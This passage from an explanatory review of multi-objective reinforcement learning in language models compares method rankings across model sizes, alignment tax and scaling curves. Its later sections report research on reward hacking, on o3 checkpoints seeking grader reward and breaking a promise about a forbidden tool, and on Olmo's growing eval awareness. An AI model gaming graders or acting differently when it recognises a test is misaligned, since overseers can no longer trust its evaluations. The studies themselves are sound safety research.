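In such groups, only length can vary. A small model that nearly always fails therefore learns to write shorter wrong answers, while a large model that nearly always succeeds learns to write shorter correct ones. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the designer probably wanted only the second result.

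Researchers also have to recheck a theorem's assumptions at each model size. Weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front if the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and a larger network comes closer to meeting this condition than GPT-2 does. Training on one reward initially changes another at a rate equal to their covariance, but this covariance is over the model's own responses, so researchers have to measure it again for each model.

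### Rankings of methods

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested whether algorithm rankings hold across model sizes. Li used OXRL, a framework that runs 51 training algorithms with the same data handling and test code. In about 240 runs on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, Li compared eight algorithms at up to four sizes and 20 variants of DPO at one size. The whole project took about 235 GPU-hours, which Li prices at roughly $705.

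The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate the dataset's solutions, while DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO trained it on its own better and worse answers. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, and KTO uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the two answers' average log probability per token. SGRPO is a version of GRPO, used here without a KL penalty. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

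| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The ranking of the five offline methods almost reverses between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with SimPO rising from last to first and SFT falling from first to last. Li concludes that rankings at 3 billion parameters and below do not predict behaviour at 7 billion, and advises developers to validate methods at the size they intend to deploy.

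The advice is sensible, but the reversal is less certain than it appears in the table. These scores come from strict marking, which requires the answer in a set format. Flexible marking accepts other formats and usually takes the last number in the response. The next table compares the two. Its figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from Li's original runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

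| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible marking, SimPO comes fourth of five at 7 billion parameters, and its lead over SFT is smaller than either score's standard error of about one point. DPO still rises from fourth to first and SFT still falls from first to last, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7. Strict marking in effect tests both correctness and format, and SimPO's win depends on the format.

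At 3 billion parameters, the results depend heavily on how strictly answer format is marked. The untrained model scores 10.7 per cent with strict marking and 62.9 per cent with flexible marking. SFT appears to improve the strict score by almost 8 points, but all three methods that Li scored with flexible marking lowered that score sharply, to 44.3 per cent for SFT, 42.9 for DPO and 40.6 for SimPO.

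Another weakness is that most of the supposedly repeated runs were identical, because a software error stopped the seed from changing the order of the training data. Li fixed the error and repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiments with three seeds per method, along with some of the 3-billion experiments. SimPO's score at 1.5 billion fell from 43.4 to 38.7 per cent, and two corrected DPO runs at 3 billion differed by 4 points. Li did not repeat the 7-billion runs, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size is based on one effective run of each method.

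Li trained small LoRA adapters at 7 billion parameters, but trained every parameter in the main comparison of smaller models. As a check, Li also used LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference from full training. However, the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO equal the full-training scores to two decimal places (18.04 and 6.90), which is surprising for two different procedures and may point to a mistake.

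SimPO's settings may also explain its poor start. Li used a β of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. To reach that margin, the better answer's average log probability per token has to be 5 higher than the worse answer's, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable on average. Hardly any pairs will meet this target, so training keeps pushing to widen the gap in nearly all of them. Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced SimPO in 2024, used a β of 2 or more.

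Li's second experiment ran each of the 20 DPO variants five times at 1.5 billion parameters. Plain DPO averaged 49.8 per cent. After a Bonferroni correction, no variant was significantly better, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2 per cent. Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about one point, but the experiment cannot measure effects that small. With five runs and a corrected threshold of 0.26 per cent, a variant needs a true lead of more than three standard deviations, or around 7 points, to pass the test four times out of five. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, had a 4.1-point lead that could therefore be real. The repeats are doubtful here too, because 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs.

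On MATH, a harder set of problems, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to support Li's description of the ranking as inverted again.

OXRL also has only one target, a correct answer, so it leaves out much of what matters for training on several rewards. It includes no SGRPO runs above 1.5 billion parameters. Its only model family, Qwen2.5, is an awkward choice for mathematics because these models can improve on mathematics tests even when the rewards are random, while Llama and OLMo models barely respond to such rewards.

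Rankings can change between model families of about the same size. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models with LoRA on the same preference dataset. GPT-5.4-mini then scored the models' answers to MT-Bench, a dialogue benchmark, out of ten.

| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
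| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

SimPO is the best method for Llama and the worst for SmolLM. ORPO had the highest average of Li's 20 variants, but here it severely degrades Llama, harms Qwen and hardly affects SmolLM. Most of the other differences are small enough to be noise. A developer who chose a method based on one model's results could choose badly for another model of the same size.

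### Sizes of effects

The size of an improvement often changes with the model, even when the method still helps. GDPO's average accuracy gain over GRPO fell from 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.6 at 7 billion, and PAMA led on both rewards at 125 million parameters but on only one at 7 billion. Such figures are hard to compare when the model, the rewards and the training settings all change together.

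Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, used almost the same training setup for Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO and LoRA on 6,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A reward model scored each response from 0 to 1 on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and the average of the four scores served as the reward. The table shows the results on 1,000 other prompts.

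| Model | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B before | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.5B after | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 7B before | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 7B after | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 14B before | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 14B after | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

All four scores rise at every size, with safety gaining most and meaningfulness least. The average gain falls from 0.14 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.10 at 7 billion and 0.08 at 14 billion. (These averages follow from the columns. The paper's own averages for the smallest model, 0.54 and 0.66, do not match its separate scores.)

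The larger models also had less room to improve. Their average scores before training were 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the smallest model. Each model closed a similar share of the gap to a perfect score, at 29, 29 and 28 per cent. In this experiment, the small model's proportional gain was a good guide to the larger models' gains, but its gain in points was larger than theirs. Three sizes with no repeated runs are too few to establish a rule, but comparisons of gains across sizes should include the starting scores.

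The same reward model scored the outputs in both training and testing, so some of the gains could come from exploiting its errors. Training had no KL penalty to limit this, and Li and colleagues monitored the outputs only by reading them. At 7 billion parameters, three annotators compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred the trained model in 72 per cent of cases and the original in 10 per cent. There was no such human comparison for the other model sizes.

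In the same paper, Li and colleagues claim that scoring objectives separately protects the balance between them, but their evidence comes only from the smallest model. When the reward model predicted the combined score directly instead of four separate scores, safety reached 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02. The policy is trained on one number in both cases, though, because the four scores are averaged first. The two reward models may have made different errors, or the difference may be due to chance.

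Results with larger models are mixed. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, improved behaviour on many other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main result with 100 steps of GRPO on GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on two newer open models. They suggest that the newer models had less room to improve, and that the synthetic training data were not good enough to teach them more.

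### Does alignment cost larger models less?

The best-known evidence that trade-offs shrink with model size comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The small models became much worse at standard language tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt and did about as well as before on tests with them.

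The paper also describes a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger reward models were better at predicting people's choices on both at once, and were less sensitive to how much data each goal had. This conflict is separate from the loss of general ability, and a model could avoid one but not the other.

Training on human preferences can also make large models worse in some respects. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that it made the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 worse at some reading and translation tests. Mixing in updates on pretraining text reversed much of the decline. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam averages of 73.7 per cent before such training and 74.0 per cent after it, but the trained model's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely.

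Small models do not always lose general ability during alignment training, either. In Li's experiments, average scores on three general tests changed by at most 0.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.6 at 7 billion. The short training and low learning rate may explain why the scores changed so little. By contrast, the 3-billion-parameter Llama in Sinha and colleagues' comparison lost about two thirds of its score when trained with ORPO. The training method and how much it changes the model can evidently matter as much as the model's size.

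A larger model can reduce a conflict between two rewards if it is more likely to write responses that satisfy both. In the four-review example, the reference model writes a long positive review 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a better model writes one 30 per cent of the time, with the probabilities of the other three reviews reduced in proportion, and β is still 0.5.

| | Original model | Better model |
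|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment and length before training | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.53, 0.46 |
| After training with equal weights | 0.62, 0.51 | 0.80, 0.74 |
| After training on sentiment alone | 0.83, 0.26 | 0.89, 0.54 |
| KL divergence with equal weights | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The better model scores much higher on both rewards at almost the same KL divergence. Training it on sentiment alone also raises the length reward, from 0.46 to 0.54, whereas the same training slightly lowered length in the original model. The apparent conflict between the rewards disappeared even though the rewards and the algorithm stayed the same. A better model could not remove a conflict between rewards for length and brevity, because no review can satisfy both.

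Some conflicts between objectives persist in very large models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that tended to mix languages in its written reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. A small experiment may therefore identify a real conflict but misjudge how much improving one objective worsens the other.

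### Predicting large runs from small ones

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows during reinforcement learning. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computing time, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the time at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000.

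Short runs can rank methods wrongly, partly because a method that improves faster may have a lower ceiling. Suppose two methods start at 30 per cent, and B is 1 for both. Method X has a ceiling of 60 per cent and makes half its gain in 1,000 hours, while Method Y has a ceiling of 70 per cent and needs 4,000 hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 38.0% |
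| 8,000 | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 16,000 | 58.2% | 62.0% |

A researcher who stopped after 1,000 hours would choose X by a wide margin, but comparing fitted curves would favour Y, provided the runs were long enough to estimate both ceilings. The same applies to several rewards if each has its own curve. An easy reward may nearly reach its ceiling before a hard one starts to rise, so a trade-off measured early can look quite different later.

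Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices raised the performance that training could eventually reach, while others mainly affected how quickly it got there. It made little difference whether they normalised advantages within each prompt's group, over the whole batch or not at all. They used a single correctness reward, so normalisation didn't have to balance one reward against another. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the large effects of normalisation in experiments with several rewards.

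These curves extrapolate a single model's training run, so they cannot predict a large model's score from a small model's. The runs they cover are also small compared with current ones. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, took about 7.1 million GPU-hours. That is 71 times the longest run in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, and 3.5 million times the two hours that the film-review tutorial takes on an older and far slower card.

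More recent work studies changes in behaviour as well as in scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They aim to give people who disagree about why a trait spreads something to measure, since most arguments on the subject are still qualitative.

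### What one narrow testbed cannot show

In a film-review experiment, the policy is trained on one kind of prompt with a fixed set of reward functions. It can earn the sentiment reward every time by praising every film, so it doesn't need to represent what the reward function measures. According to Lambert, large runs now use about a million environments, each a task with its own scoring. No simple habit earns a reward in all of them, but a policy might do so by working out what is being scored in each one.

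Invented numbers illustrate the pressure. Suppose each task has a local habit that a model follows with odds of 1 in 100, and a general reward-seeking strategy has odds of 1 in a million. Both earn full reward, and each round of training multiplies the odds of any strategy it reinforces by 1.1. After 200 rounds on one task, both have grown equally, so the local habit is still 10,000 times as likely. If the 200 rounds are spread over 20 tasks, each local habit is reinforced in only ten rounds and its odds grow by a factor of 2.6. The general strategy is reinforced in all 200, so its odds grow by a factor of about 190 million and it becomes far more likely than any local habit.

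*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to develop the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, greater diversity can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. On a log-log plot of these two quantities, the boundary between training that produces reward-seeking and training that doesn't is nearly a straight line. Real training is more complicated because reward-seeking may earn less reward than a good task-specific habit, and what a model learns on one task can spread to others.

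In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in a much larger model, OpenAI's o3, using several checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run before any safety training. By reward-seeking they mean that a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one test, a late checkpoint answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and also shown stray text indicating that the grader rewarded even ones.

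Neither a single example nor teaching a model one fact about its grader is enough to measure the tendency. A model that learns the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in Python) and the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences.

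The grader gap is the rate at which a model uses comprehensions in the copy whose documents say the grader likes them, minus the rate in the other copy. If the rates are 80 and 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap, and one that ignores both the grader's and the developer's preferences has a gap of zero. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that the same design could measure other tendencies that models may hide when they recognise a test.

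The gap between the grader and another authority tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, whether that authority was the user, the developer or a fictional EU law. Gaps between the other authorities stayed comparatively small, so the model had not just become more obedient in general. In two tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one of these tests, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and was then given a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

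Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose tendencies they knew better. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit faulty rewards raised its gap from 33 to 86 points, while the gap changed much less for a weaker reward exploiter based on Kimi K2.5. They also trained three models to please a particular authority, and the measure identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks.

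The o3 trend comes from one company's run. In a first attempt to find it elsewhere, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little or too uniform training to produce it, but differences in the models or in the replication could also explain the result.

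Longer training did change Olmo in another way. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. Statements that it might be in an evaluation appeared roughly twice as often in the later version's outputs. Recognising a test differs from seeking reward, but both can make behaviour in tests a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, and a two-hour run would probably reveal neither.

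When a model is trained on several rewards, a measured trade-off may partly reflect what the model expects its grader to reward. A model might balance helpfulness and honesty well in tests because it expects graders to reward honesty, then balance them differently when it expects graders to reward only finished tasks. Measuring rewards at more preference vectors would not expose this, because every measurement would use the same kind of test.

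Small models can also show how much the outcome depends on chance when the rewards leave many options open. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model choose its own rewards during GRPO. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently, though they started from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order. Some models claimed to have feelings, one wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another praised its own answers to raise its score. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and the self-chosen reward is unusually loose. Still, a researcher who ran only three seeds could easily have mistaken one of these outcomes for a general effect of the method.

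### How developers combine rewards

Large developers often avoid putting every objective into one weighted sum. Lambert describes a three-stage recipe that developers adopted in 2026. They start with shared initial training, then train a separate specialist for each domain, such as coding or mathematics, and finally combine the specialists in one model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In this last stage, the final model writes its own responses and learns to match a specialist's token probabilities. MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the approach, and DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it.

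This resembles the small-model methods that train one policy per reward and combine them afterwards. There is also a mathematical link. If several teachers guided the same response with weights w_k, the model would minimise

w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + … + w_N · KL(π ‖ π_N),

and the best policy would be the weighted product that multi-objective decoding approximates. If each prompt has only one specialist, however, the weights play no role. The approach then keeps training for one domain from interfering with another, but each specialist's own rewards still have to settle conflicts within a domain, for example between correct and short answers.

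Published accounts of larger models describe fairly simple ways to combine conflicting rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* adds its rewards for reasoning, general quality and language consistency. DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. This agrees with small-model findings that a learned reward is useful only up to a point, although DeepSeek limited the training time instead of constraining the reward. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines rule-based rewards for correct outcomes, length and language. For general tasks, it uses a language model to score responses against a separate rubric for each prompt.

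*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on a model with a trillion parameters, describes penalising responses that exceed a length limit. Moonshot also added a loss on high-quality data to stop the model from forgetting it during reinforcement learning, much as Ouyang and colleagues did with pretraining text. Even at that size, the developers took precautions against extra rewards damaging existing abilities.

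None of these accounts describes recalculating reward weights from gradients at every step, as MGDA does. Developers publish only part of what they try, so this doesn't show that such methods fail in large models. But Lambert describes reinforcement learning at this scale as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, with the learning signal coming mainly from the data. A developer can shift the balance between objectives by changing the mix of prompts as well as the weights, but experiments with one fixed set of film reviews don't test changes to the prompt mix.
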